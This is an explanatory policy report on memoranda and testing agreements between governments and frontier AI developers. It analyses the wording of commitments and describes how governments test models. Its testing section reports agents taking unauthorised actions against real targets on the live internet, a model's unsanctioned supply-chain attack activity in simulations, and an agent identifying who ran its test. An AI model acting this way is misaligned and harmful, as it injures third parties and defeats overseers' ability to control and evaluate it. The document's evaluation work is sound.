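# Safety, supply chain security and research commitments in government partnerships with AI developers

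## What government partnerships with AI developers are

A government partnership with an AI developer is an agreement in which a state and a company that trains its own large AI models set out what they intend to do together. Most are memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which are signed statements of intent that usually have no legal force. Since 2024, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea have signed agreements with one or more of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These companies work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Many agreements deal mainly with economic growth and the use of AI in public services. Most also include promises about safety and research, and a few mention the security of the AI supply chain.

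The United Kingdom and Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, signed a memorandum of understanding on 13 February 2025. The signatories were Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is about a page long, and its most concrete subject is using AI to help citizens find government information and services online. On safety, the two sides said they would continue joint research into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests and studies advanced models. Supply chain security gets one line in a list of subjects the parties meant to explore, which also includes scientific research, help for start-ups, and Anthropic's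 Economic Index, a body of data on how people use its models.

Australia followed on 1 April 2026 with a somewhat longer text, which the Australian Government (2026) published in full. The safety section provides for technical exchanges with safety institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic also said it would look for chances to work with Australian universities, including on AI safety research. Supply chain security has its own heading, but the only clause under it is about forecasting the infrastructure that frontier AI will need in Australia and the surrounding region, and making the country a regional hub.

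The Australian clause uses the term "supply chain security" narrowly, to refer to having enough capacity. The term ordinarily means protecting everything an AI system depends on against theft, tampering and loss of supply. That includes chips, power, data centres, software, data, suppliers and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Readers therefore cannot assume that the phrase in an MOU covers stolen weights or compromised software.

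### What each side wants

Governments want to know early what new models can do, but a company sees the abilities of its next model months before the public does, and a ministry cannot see them without the company's help. The American agreements of August 2024 set up access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the US Commerce Department. The British government asked for more than model access in its December 2025 agreement with Google's AI laboratory. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) also covers the exchange of information about signs that AI progress is speeding up and about effects on the economy.

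Investment is a second motive, and it gets more space in press releases than in the agreements. When DSIT (2025) announced the Google DeepMind agreement, it credited a wider US–UK technology pact with helping to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in a single month, but according to the notes in the same release, the MOU includes no financial commitments. By contrast, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced in *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had committed more than S$300 million in Singapore, along with an applied AI laboratory meant to grow to more than 200 roles.

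Governments also use the developers' tools. British officials already use Consult, a program that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and sorts public responses to consultations in minutes, a job that DSIT says takes officials weeks. Koh (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety* that more than 1,500 officers of Singapore's government technology agency write and maintain software with Claude Code.

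Governments also sign partnerships to meet policy targets. Australia's National AI Plan commits the government to enter arrangements with leading AI companies, so signing one counts as progress on the plan even before either party acts on it. Microsoft's MOU of April 2026 was the second under the plan, according to GovTech Review's *Federal government signs AI MOU with Microsoft* (2026). South Korea, by contrast, opened talks with Anthropic to widen its choice of partners, having signed with OpenAI in October 2025 on developing the AI industry, public-sector use and talent, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea in early talks with Anthropic on AI cooperation*.

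The agreements give companies access to ministers and officials, a reputation for being trustworthy, and customers. Anthropic's agreements in Asia coincided with office openings, which makes the commercial interest plain. According to Anthropic, Amodei met the prime minister, signed a memorandum with Japan's AI Safety Institute, and called Japan "a vital hub for growing our business" in the week in October 2025 when the company opened its Tokyo office. Anthropic opened its Seoul office on 17 June 2026, and the science ministry announced an MOU with it the next day. In Singapore, the company announced the MOU at its office opening on 14 October 2026. Koh counted 12 local vacancies on the company's site that day, in sales, marketing, recruitment and finance.

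The safety promises may still be sincere, since a company can want both a safer product and a larger market. Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann gave a plausible technical reason for the Singapore agreement: outside testers help because nobody knows exactly what a newly trained model can do. But a government often deals with the same company in several roles. Singapore exchanges safety information with Anthropic and uses its products, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion funding round in the company in February 2026.

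Critics see a risk of regulatory capture. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggests that regulators who come to depend on OpenAI's tools will be more inclined to favour the company in policy. This is an inference about motive, and the article cites no decision that favoured OpenAI as a result. It also points out that the loose agreement benefits the government, since Britain remains free to accept a rival's offer. The British and Australian governments seem to have considered the risk of favouritism. Their MOUs keep procurement separate, and the Australian one also rules out preferential treatment in grants and regulatory decisions.

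### Five instruments

News reports tend to call all of these arrangements "partnerships" or "deals", but they fall into five types, which differ in who signs them and what a government can expect to receive.

- Broad MOU: a minister and a company's chief executive sign a general statement of intent that ranges over many subjects. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is typical, with sections on adoption, infrastructure and the exchange of technical information about risks.
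- Testing agreement with a government institute: the company lets a specialist public body examine its models. The most valuable part is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing by an outside party before the public gets the model.
- Cooperative research agreement: staff on both sides study a question together. Under the one in UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, the two teams share data and publish jointly. Their initial subjects are AI's effect on the economy and the monitoring of "chains of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out on the way to an answer.
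- Joint public pledge: several companies make the same promise at once, as when the leaders of several of them signed a voluntary White House accord on internal and external reviews in September 2026, reported in KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).
- Procurement contract: the government pays and the company owes it a product or service, which a court can enforce. The price of that certainty is time. Greg Barbaccia, the US government's chief information officer, spoke of "a year-long procurement exercise" in MeriTalk's *Commerce Positions National AI Center as Gateway for Federal AI Adoption*.

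A document's title doesn't reliably indicate its type. NIST called its 2024 testing agreements "Memorandums of Understanding" (MOUs), and UK AISI uses the same term for its research agreement with Google DeepMind. Governments also sign MOUs with one another, which place no obligations on companies. The British and American institutes signed one in 2024 to develop tests together (US Department of Commerce, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*).

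Some agreements do not fit a single type. In June 2026 Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), signed an MOU with Microsoft on research, information sharing and policy. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* lists joint work on the safety of AI agents, tests in several languages, and a white paper on how governments and infrastructure operators should arrange access to frontier models. Its subject matter makes the MOU closest to a cooperative research agreement. Few of these agreements include a deliverable like the white paper, whose existence anyone can check.

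Japan's memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic covers the exchange of information and good practice on how companies evaluate their models, according to the summary in Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). The summary does not mention the institute getting access to a model, so it would be wrong to count the memorandum as a testing agreement.

### The government institutes

Two public bodies do much of the work under these agreements. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until the British government renamed it in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is why DSIT's broad memoranda of understanding rely on it for their safety clauses.

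The Biden administration established the US AI Safety Institute within NIST after an executive order of 2023. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the task list reproduced in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI's work includes making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, and assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries. Its main role stayed more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

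The body's latest name followed a presidential directive telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", covered in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. By 12 October 2026, press reports such as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* were calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). From here on, this report uses CAISI, the name in the body's May 2026 agreements, for every period.

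CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research.

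The most important change to the companies' commitments came earlier. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the parties to the existing partnerships had also renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The release includes neither the old terms nor the new ones, so outsiders checking whether OpenAI or Anthropic kept its 2024 promise cannot tell from it which parts still apply.

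Japan, South Korea and Singapore also have AI safety institutes. Australia's was still being set up on 25 May 2026, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The MOU with Anthropic had listed it as a partner for technical exchanges eight weeks earlier.

### The main agreements, 2024 to 2026

The table sorts the agreements by date and by which of the three strands (safety, supply chain security, research) appear in the public record. "Full text" means the government has published the agreement itself. In the other rows, the strands come from an announcement, an official summary or a press report, and the signed document may contain more. Anthropic's account of the Korean agreement mentions Korean-language safety evaluation and the exchange of information on cyber threats. Asia Today's *글로벌 AI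 안전 동맹 추진”…앤트로픽과 ‘맞손’ 잡은 과기부* adds safety evaluation of autonomous AI agents.

| Date | Parties | Instrument | Strands | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 Aug 2024 | US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) with OpenAI and with Anthropic | Testing agreements | Safety, research | Press release, NIST |
| 13 Feb 2025 | UK and Anthropic | Broad MOU | Safety, supply chain, research | Full text, DSIT |
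| 21 Jul 2025 | UK and OpenAI | Broad MOU | Safety, research | Full text, DSIT |
| 29 Oct 2025 | Japan AISI and Anthropic | Cooperative research agreement | Safety, research | Official summary, Japan AISI |
| 11 Dec 2025 | UK and Google DeepMind | Broad MOU | Safety, research | Full text, DSIT |
| Dec 2025 | UK AISI and Google DeepMind | Cooperative research agreement | Safety, research | Announcement, UK AISI |
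| 1 Apr 2026 | Australia and Anthropic | Broad MOU | Safety, supply chain, research | Full text, Australian Government |
| 5 May 2026 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Testing agreements | Safety, research | Press release, NIST |
| 20 May 2026 | Singapore (MDDI) and OpenAI | Broad MOU | Research, with the education sector | Press release, MDDI |
| 12 Jun 2026 | Singapore (IMDA) and Microsoft | Cooperative research agreement | Safety, research | Press report, CNA |
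| 18 Jun 2026 | South Korea and Anthropic | Broad MOU | Safety | Company announcement, Anthropic; press report, Asia Today |
| 14 Oct 2026 | Singapore (MDDI) and Anthropic | Broad MOU | Safety | Press report, Koh |

Safety is in every row except Singapore's agreement with OpenAI, but what governments get under their safety commitments varies a good deal. UK AISI is promised priority technical access to Google DeepMind's frontier models. Singapore's MOU with Anthropic also covers safety evaluation, but Anthropic's Michael Sellitto told reporters on the day of the announcement that it does not give Singapore priority access to unreleased models.

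Supply chain security appears in only two rows, both for agreements with Anthropic. Both agreements also refer to Anthropic's Economic Index, so the company may have brought a standard list of topics to each negotiation, though neither document shows who drafted which line. Other agreements touch on the subject without using the words "supply chain". OpenAI's MOU with the UK has a section on infrastructure. GovTech Review's *Microsoft signs MOU with government on cybersecurity and infrastructure* (2026) describes a further MOU that Microsoft signed with Australia's home affairs minister in June 2026, covering secure cloud services, cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure.

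Only four of the twelve rows describe agreements whose full text has been published, and all four are broad MOUs. (Australia's April agreement with Microsoft, which the Australian Government (2026) also published, would be a fifth.) The public knows about the testing agreements, under which companies hand over unreleased models, through press releases. The agreements with the most specific duties are therefore the hardest to check from outside.

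## Reading and drafting a commitment

The published MOUs are a few pages long at most, so a reader can apply the six-question test to every clause. The test also helps drafters, because a question left unanswered at signing will still be unanswered when someone checks whether the company kept its word.

1. Who acts? If a clause has no subject, or its subject is "the partnership", each side can wait for the other.
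2. What do they do? A reader needs to be able to tell the promised act from a general attitude or a conversation about future acts.
3. How much? A single phone call could satisfy a promise of "technical exchanges".
4. By when? A promise without a date can never be late. OpenAI's plan for more than 200 roles in Singapore has a number, but MDDI gives the timing only as "in the next few years".
5. What record proves it? Someone has to write down that the act took place, in a form outsiders can see. Without that, they have only the parties' word for it.
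6. What follows if they do not do it? In a non-binding document this need not be a penalty. The signatories could agree to meet, to publish the failure or to end the arrangement.

### Verbs, from firm to loose

The verb mostly determines what a party has promised to do. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) gives its officials a table of suitable words in *Australia’s practice for concluding less-than-treaty status instruments*. Treaties use "shall" and create "obligations", while non-binding documents use "will" and create "commitments". DFAT wrote the guidance for MOUs with foreign governments, but the MOUs with AI developers use much the same vocabulary. In such a text, "will" is about the firmest word available, but it does not signal a legal duty.

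The verbs in the British and Australian MOUs fall roughly into this order:

- "Will" or "commits to", followed by a definite act. Microsoft "commits to meeting" the Australian government's expectations for data centres.
- "Will seek to". Google DeepMind "will seek to develop" a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum, so an honest attempt is enough.
- "Intends to". This describes a plan on the day of signing, and a party can later change its plans without having said anything untrue.
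- "Explore". A few meetings keep this promise, whatever comes of them. "Will explore" is hardly stronger, because the only thing the party will do is look.
- "May include" or "could include". What follows is a list of examples, and the party owes none of them.

Words such as "recognises" and "welcomes" come below all of these, since they express an opinion and promise no act.

Announcements often state a commitment more weakly or more strongly than the agreement does. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which signed for Australia, summarised Microsoft's "commits to meeting" as "intends to". Anthropic's signed MOU with Australia refers to "technical exchanges and collaborations", but the company announced that it would share its findings on model capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations. Britain's MOU with Google DeepMind has the two sides supporting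 the launch of automated laboratories but gives no date. According to the UK government's *AI to accelerate national renewal and growth*, the company would open its first one in 2026.

Anyone judging whether the parties kept a commitment should treat the signed text as their promise to each other. An announcement that is firmer than the signed text is a separate public promise by whoever made it, and it's fair to hold them to that as well.

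### The Australia–Anthropic MOU, scored

The MOU that the Australian Government published has nine operative clauses, numbered 2.1 to 5.3. In the table, a clause gets 1 point for each question that its text, or a document it refers to, answers clearly, ½ for a partial answer and 0 for no answer. The maximum score for a clause is 6.

| Clause | Content | Who | What | How much | By when | Record | If not done | Total |
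|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Technical exchanges with safety institutions | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.2 | Anthropic "will also explore" a larger presence and work with universities, including on AI safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.1 | Use of the Economic Index to study AI's effects, with attention to four sectors | ½ | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| 3.2 | Anthropic "recognises" the need for more energy and "welcomes" talks on it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
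| 3.3 | Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with the data centre expectations | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 3½ |
| 4.1 | Forecasts of infrastructure needs | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5.1 | Support for start-ups, research, education and skills | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 5.2 | Anthropic "intends to take steps" towards sharing access to its infrastructure, and will support workers' skills | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
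| 5.3 | Exploring work with the public service | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| All | | 6½ | 3 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 11½ of 54 |

The scores are judgements, and another reader might change some of them by half a point, but the overall pattern would stay the same. No clause has a date, and only clause 3.3 has any answer to the last two questions.

Five clauses (2.1, 3.1, 4.1, 5.1 and 5.3) take their subject and governing verb from clause 1.4, in which "the parties intend to cooperate and align efforts". Both sides are therefore responsible for the main safety clause, and neither has to act first.

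A low score means outsiders will find the promise hard to check. It does not show that the parties were insincere or that nothing will happen. The Australian Government's ministers announced the MOU in fairly modest terms, saying that it "states Anthropic's intent" to work with the AI Safety Institute and "outlines options for future collaboration".

Microsoft's MOU with the same department, signed three weeks later, shows that firmer wording was possible. In the text the Australian Government published, Microsoft itself "will engage in technical exchanges and collaborative research", including on methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities. It also intends to study with the AI Safety Institute how people come to rely too heavily on chatbots or become emotionally dependent on them. The MOU still sets no dates or quantities, but a reader can at least tell whether research on those subjects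 exists. Looser wording is still used elsewhere. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore to evaluate AI models* again described the company's safety promise as holding "technical exchanges".

### Why clause 3.3 is firmer

Clause 3.3 takes most of its points from the Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026), published on 23 March, nine days before the signing. The document sets out five expectations, covering the national interest, energy, water, jobs, and research and local capability. Some are quite specific. Operators should pay their share of the cost of transmission lines, report openly on their water use, and give start-ups and researchers access to computing power on favourable terms.

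Under the document, Commonwealth regulators will also not prioritise energy-intensive proposals unless they align closely with the expectations. A company that ignores the expectations may therefore wait longer for approval, whether or not it has signed an MOU. Anthropic's signature adds a public promise, which makes it more embarrassing to depart from the expectations later.

The clause seems to have come from the government's side. In March 2026, the acting deputy secretary of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources emailed Anthropic asking to discuss how the MOU could recognise the expectations, according to emails released with the department's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026). A day or so later, a colleague asked staff to draft a suggested edit. A government can evidently get a firm clause by bringing its own standard to the negotiation, even at a late stage.

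The clause still has limits. "Align" is softer than "comply", and many of the expectations are qualified by phrases such as "where possible". *AI infrastructure expectations*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, noted that the government had left implementation to future processes. The expectations also apply only to new or expanded developments in Australia. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, at the time of signing Anthropic was building its own data centres only in the United States and bought space from other operators elsewhere. The firmest promise in the MOU may therefore have little practical effect until Anthropic builds in Australia.

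The clause also leaves unclear whether Anthropic must follow later versions of the expectations. A drafter who relies on an outside standard should give its date and say whether later updates apply.

### Safety and research in three British MOUs

The three British MOUs come from one department within ten months, and only the last has more specific wording. The table applies the same scoring to the safety clause in each MOU, as published by DSIT.

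| MOU | Safety | Research | Term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2025 | The parties "will continue" research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks, and work to reduce those risks | Safety research falls under the same sentence; science is a subject for "exploring" | None | 1½ |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | The parties "will collaborate" to understand and reduce risks; details follow "may include" | "Exploring safety research collaborations", also after "may include" | None | 1½ |
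| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | The company "will deepen" its work with UK AISI and provide "priority technical access" to frontier models | Joint research on safety, security and resilience; priority access for British scientists to four named tools | 36 months | 2½ |

The phrase "will continue" in DSIT's MOU with Anthropic is firm but hard to measure. It commits the two sides to as much work as they were already doing, but the MOU does not describe that work. Readers would need to know the earlier arrangement to tell whether the work had grown, shrunk or stopped.

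The OpenAI text looks more detailed, but the details are optional. The DSIT version says the collaboration "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information and joint work on safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help. OpenAI and the government could do neither and still say they had collaborated.

Only the Google DeepMind text promises access to models. That access is "priority", but the text doesn't define the word or specify whom UK AISI comes ahead of or how many days it gets with a model before release. The promise to British scientists uses the same word, and the two sides signed before working out what it meant. According to the UK government, they would "now work together to determine priority access".

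As reported, the DSIT MOU lasts 36 months from the date of the last signature. The published version omits the signature dates, but if the last one fell on or about 11 December 2025, the MOU runs until about December 2028. The term earns half a point for "by when" because it sets an end date for the whole arrangement but no deadline for any task within it. The other two British MOUs and the Australian ones have no term. By comparison, DFAT's model text stays in effect until one side gives at least six months' written notice.

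### What the closing lines protect

All five MOUs end with lines that limit their effect.

The line on legal effect protects both sides from a claim that the MOU was really a contract. Britain's MOUs are "voluntary, not legally binding", and Australia's are statements of intent. According to DFAT, the participants' intention decides the status of a document between governments, so it helps to state that intention plainly. The British texts also say they are "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so the MOU cannot weaken a contract the parties already have.

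The procurement line protects rival suppliers and protects the government from their complaints. Under Google DeepMind's version, which is the fullest, taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition, so the line also protects Google from exclusion. The parties also do not intend to do anything that would create a conflict of interest in later purchases. Such a conflict could arise because, under the same MOU, Google DeepMind may lend engineers to departments while it explores selling them a "Gemini for Government" service. A supplier that helps a department work out what it needs could have an advantage when the department buys. The Australian texts extend the protection to grants and regulatory decisions.

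A clause ruling out financial commitments protects the public budget. The Google DeepMind MOU "does not create any financial commitments" for either the government or the company, so any investment that ministers mention alongside it needs a separate document to support it. Australia's MOUs have no such clause. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) told ministers in a submission that the Microsoft MOU would include no financial commitment by the government, but that assurance relies on the MOU containing no promise to pay.

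None of these lines requires vague clauses. A company can name a date and a quantity in a document that no court will enforce.

### Two clauses rewritten

The safety clause below rewrites clause 2.1 of the Australian MOU. It includes the two activities Anthropic announced on the day of signing, sharing findings and running joint evaluations, and adds what clause 2.1 lacks. The numbers are placeholders for negotiation.

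> For each new frontier model, Anthropic will give Australia's AI Safety Institute its written findings on dangerous capabilities at least 10 working days before public release. Anthropic and the Institute will complete two joint evaluations a year, the first within six months of signing. A schedule will list the models and subjects covered, and both parties will review it every January. Within 30 days of each release or evaluation, the Institute will publish a notice giving the model, date and subject. The findings may stay confidential. If Anthropic cannot deliver for any reason, including a request from another government, it will tell the Institute in writing within five working days, and the Institute will publish that fact. After two missed deliveries in 12 months, the minister and Anthropic's chief executive will meet within 30 days and publish what they decide.

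The wording about another government is there because of events in Britain. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports in autumn 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. A Reuters report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), then relayed the Telegraph's account that Washington had dropped the request. A company that receives such a request may be unable to keep its promise to its partner, but it can still tell the partner so.

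Clause 2.2 of the Australian MOU, in which Anthropic "will also explore" work with universities, needs more revision because it doesn't commit Anthropic to any specific action. The revised version uses API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models.

> Anthropic will provide A$1 million in API credits for AI safety research at Australian universities within 24 months of signing, through at least five grants. A panel appointed by Australia's AI Safety Institute will choose the projects and make its first awards within six months. Anthropic will release each grant within 30 days of the award. Every June, the Institute will publish the recipients, the amounts granted and used, and any resulting papers. If Anthropic releases a grant late or not at all, the Institute will publish the shortfall within 30 days and Anthropic will add the missing amount to the next round.

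This much detail was possible in April 2026. On the day it signed the MOU, Anthropic announced A$3 million in API credits for four named Australian institutions. Those credits were for medical research and computing education, so they did not fulfil the MOU's clause on safety research. A drafter who copied the research clause into a British MOU would also have to change the closing line on money, by limiting it to government spending or by moving the credits to a separate grant letter.

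### When loose wording makes sense

Speed is the usual reason for leaving these details out. An Australian assistant minister discussed the MOU with Amodei on 18 February 2026, and the two sides signed six weeks later. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources told ministers the MOU would work like a "head agreement", and that departments might negotiate details later on subjects such as AI safety. Speed is a good reason if the details follow. For Microsoft, they did in at least one area. Officials mentioned separate talks with the home affairs department in April, and the company signed an MOU with the home affairs minister in June. But neither of the Australian MOUs sets a date for further arrangements, which could have been done in one sentence.

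Changing technology is a better reason, at least for leaving out what to test. A list of tests written in 2024 would have missed much of what worried governments two years later, and CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Changing technology is a weaker reason for leaving out when the testing happens or who reports on it. The rewritten safety clause therefore puts the models and subjects in a schedule with a yearly review and keeps the deadlines in the main text.

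Withholding test results that could help an attacker is justified, and a company may also want to keep its release dates confidential. A separate confidentiality deed can cover both. Papers released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) show that its acting deputy secretary emailed Anthropic an updated MOU and a confidentiality deed on 13 March 2026. Even with such a deed, the public text can still require a notice that an exchange took place.

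Sometimes a government can get only a loose promise or none. Britain has no major AI developer and cannot insist on much, yet voluntary agreements have given UK AISI access to models before release. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told reporters that AISI's scientists were testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Such a government may have to accept a commitment without amounts or deadlines. The public record should be the last thing it gives up, because a dated public notice takes the company very little effort and shows everyone when the access stops.

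## Safety: government testing of models

Testing is the most concrete activity governments have obtained under the safety clauses so far. A company gives a public body access to a model, and the body's staff give the model tasks that show what it could do if misused or left unsupervised. Most steps, from when the public body first learns of a model to when it retests the model after release, involve a choice that the two sides can settle in writing beforehand.

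### What the American agreements have produced

Besides access to new models, the August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST. CAISI also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* dates the British posts on these tests to 19 November and 18 December 2024, so each agreement led to a public result within four months.

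The best evidence that testing changed a product comes from September 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic published posts describing specific security improvements they had made because of research and evaluations that CAISI conducted with UK AISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025). Both companies gain from looking cooperative, so their accounts are not neutral, but they also acknowledged that outsiders had found weaknesses in their systems. NIST did not say how many problems the testers found or how many remained.

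According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the May 2026 agreements brought every major American developer of frontier models into voluntary testing before release. The article also notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing, so a later administration could close it without asking Congress.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models, according to NIST. The agreements therefore led to regular work, but the total is weak evidence of coverage because NIST did not break it down by company, type of risk or whether the test came before release. A company could have released an important model untested without changing the total. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public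 transparency about testing.

### Notice and access

Testers need notice of a new model so that they can reserve staff and computing power. Notice given a fixed period before release, such as 30 days, is easy for both sides to check, but a company that brings a launch forward may cut the notice short. Notice at an earlier point, such as the start or end of training, gives testers longer to prepare but requires the company to reveal commercial plans, including plans for models it may never release.

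The parties also have to decide which models require notice. One possible trigger is the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and an earlier American threshold was 10²⁶. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, explains that such a threshold is appealing because a developer can measure the computing used and knows the amount before training begins. But a company can keep a model just under the limit, or add dangerous abilities later with training that uses little computing. She therefore recommends using the threshold only to select models for closer inspection, and combining it with tests of what they can do and checks for significant changes after the main training.

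Government testers can use a model through a connection to the company's servers or run a copy on government computers. A connection is quicker to arrange and leaves the weights with the company, but the company may be able to see the test questions, and it controls which version answers them. A government copy keeps the questions private and the version fixed, but it creates a second place from which the weights could be stolen. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract malicious actors. A connection is probably enough for most tests if the company agrees in writing not to keep the questions or train on them.

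Some governments, such as Singapore under its MOU with Anthropic, get no priority access to unreleased models. According to Koh, organisations in Singapore can apply to Anthropic's cyber verification programme, like organisations anywhere else. Singapore can still learn a good deal by testing released models, for example in the languages its people use, but it cannot rely on the MOU to learn about a danger before the public has the model.

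### Safeguards on or off

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Testing these versions shows the capabilities an attacker would gain by bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights, while testing with safeguards in place shows how the model would respond to an ordinary user.

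Testers need both results because the difference between them shows how effective the safeguards are. They also need to attack the safeguards directly. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique for defeating the protections on the best-defended systems, which is a good reason not to judge a model only by what it refuses. Microsoft's agreement with CAISI covers both models and safeguards, according to a statement by the company's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

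Testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in July 2026 it ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks to compare the old network with the new one. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, both in configurations that customers cannot buy. An agreement that covers such versions should therefore state who secures the test environment, who can stop a run and who informs any victims.

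### Cyber, biology, chemistry and loss of control

UK AISI tests whether models can be misused for cyberattacks or in chemistry and biology, whether they can act autonomously, and how strong their safeguards are. A government with a small team has to choose between covering all of these areas thinly and covering one or two well. Covering them all makes surprises less likely. If the team has rare expertise or access to secret information about threats, it is better suited to concentrating on a few areas, which also produces results that are harder to dispute.

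For cyber risks, testers can measure success directly, because a model either gets into a practice system or does not. Testers choose between short exercises that test one skill and long simulated attacks. Short exercises are cheap to repeat and make models easy to compare. Long attacks are closer to real crime, but they cost more and testers can run fewer.

Biology and chemistry are harder to test because testers cannot let a model complete a weapon to see whether it would work. They can ask hundreds of questions and score the answers automatically, which is quick but mostly measures knowledge. UK AISI has also developed longer tasks for evaluating models as scientific assistants. In October 2026 it reported a test of whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. The test matters for policy because restricting access to a tool achieves less if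 an agent can recreate it. Details of method are more useful to an attacker in these fields, so there is a stronger case for publishing only a general conclusion.

Loss of control means that a model acts against its developers' or users' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) presents results on basic skills a model would need first, simplified AI research, and simplified versions of copying itself to other computers. These tasks measure ability. To study whether a model would use that ability unprompted, testers put it in a realistic situation and observe what it does. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations can reveal tendencies that ability tests would not, although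 a model that recognises the exercise may behave differently. In another UK AISI exercise, an agent inside a closed test environment worked out which organisation was running it.

### Open or classified tests

CAISI's 2026 agreements support testing in classified settings. According to NIST, evaluators from across government may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. Classified testing lets evaluators use what intelligence agencies know about real attackers, and it keeps test questions out of the training data for later models. But fewer people can check the work. A developer may also learn that its model failed without learning why, which makes the problem harder to fix.

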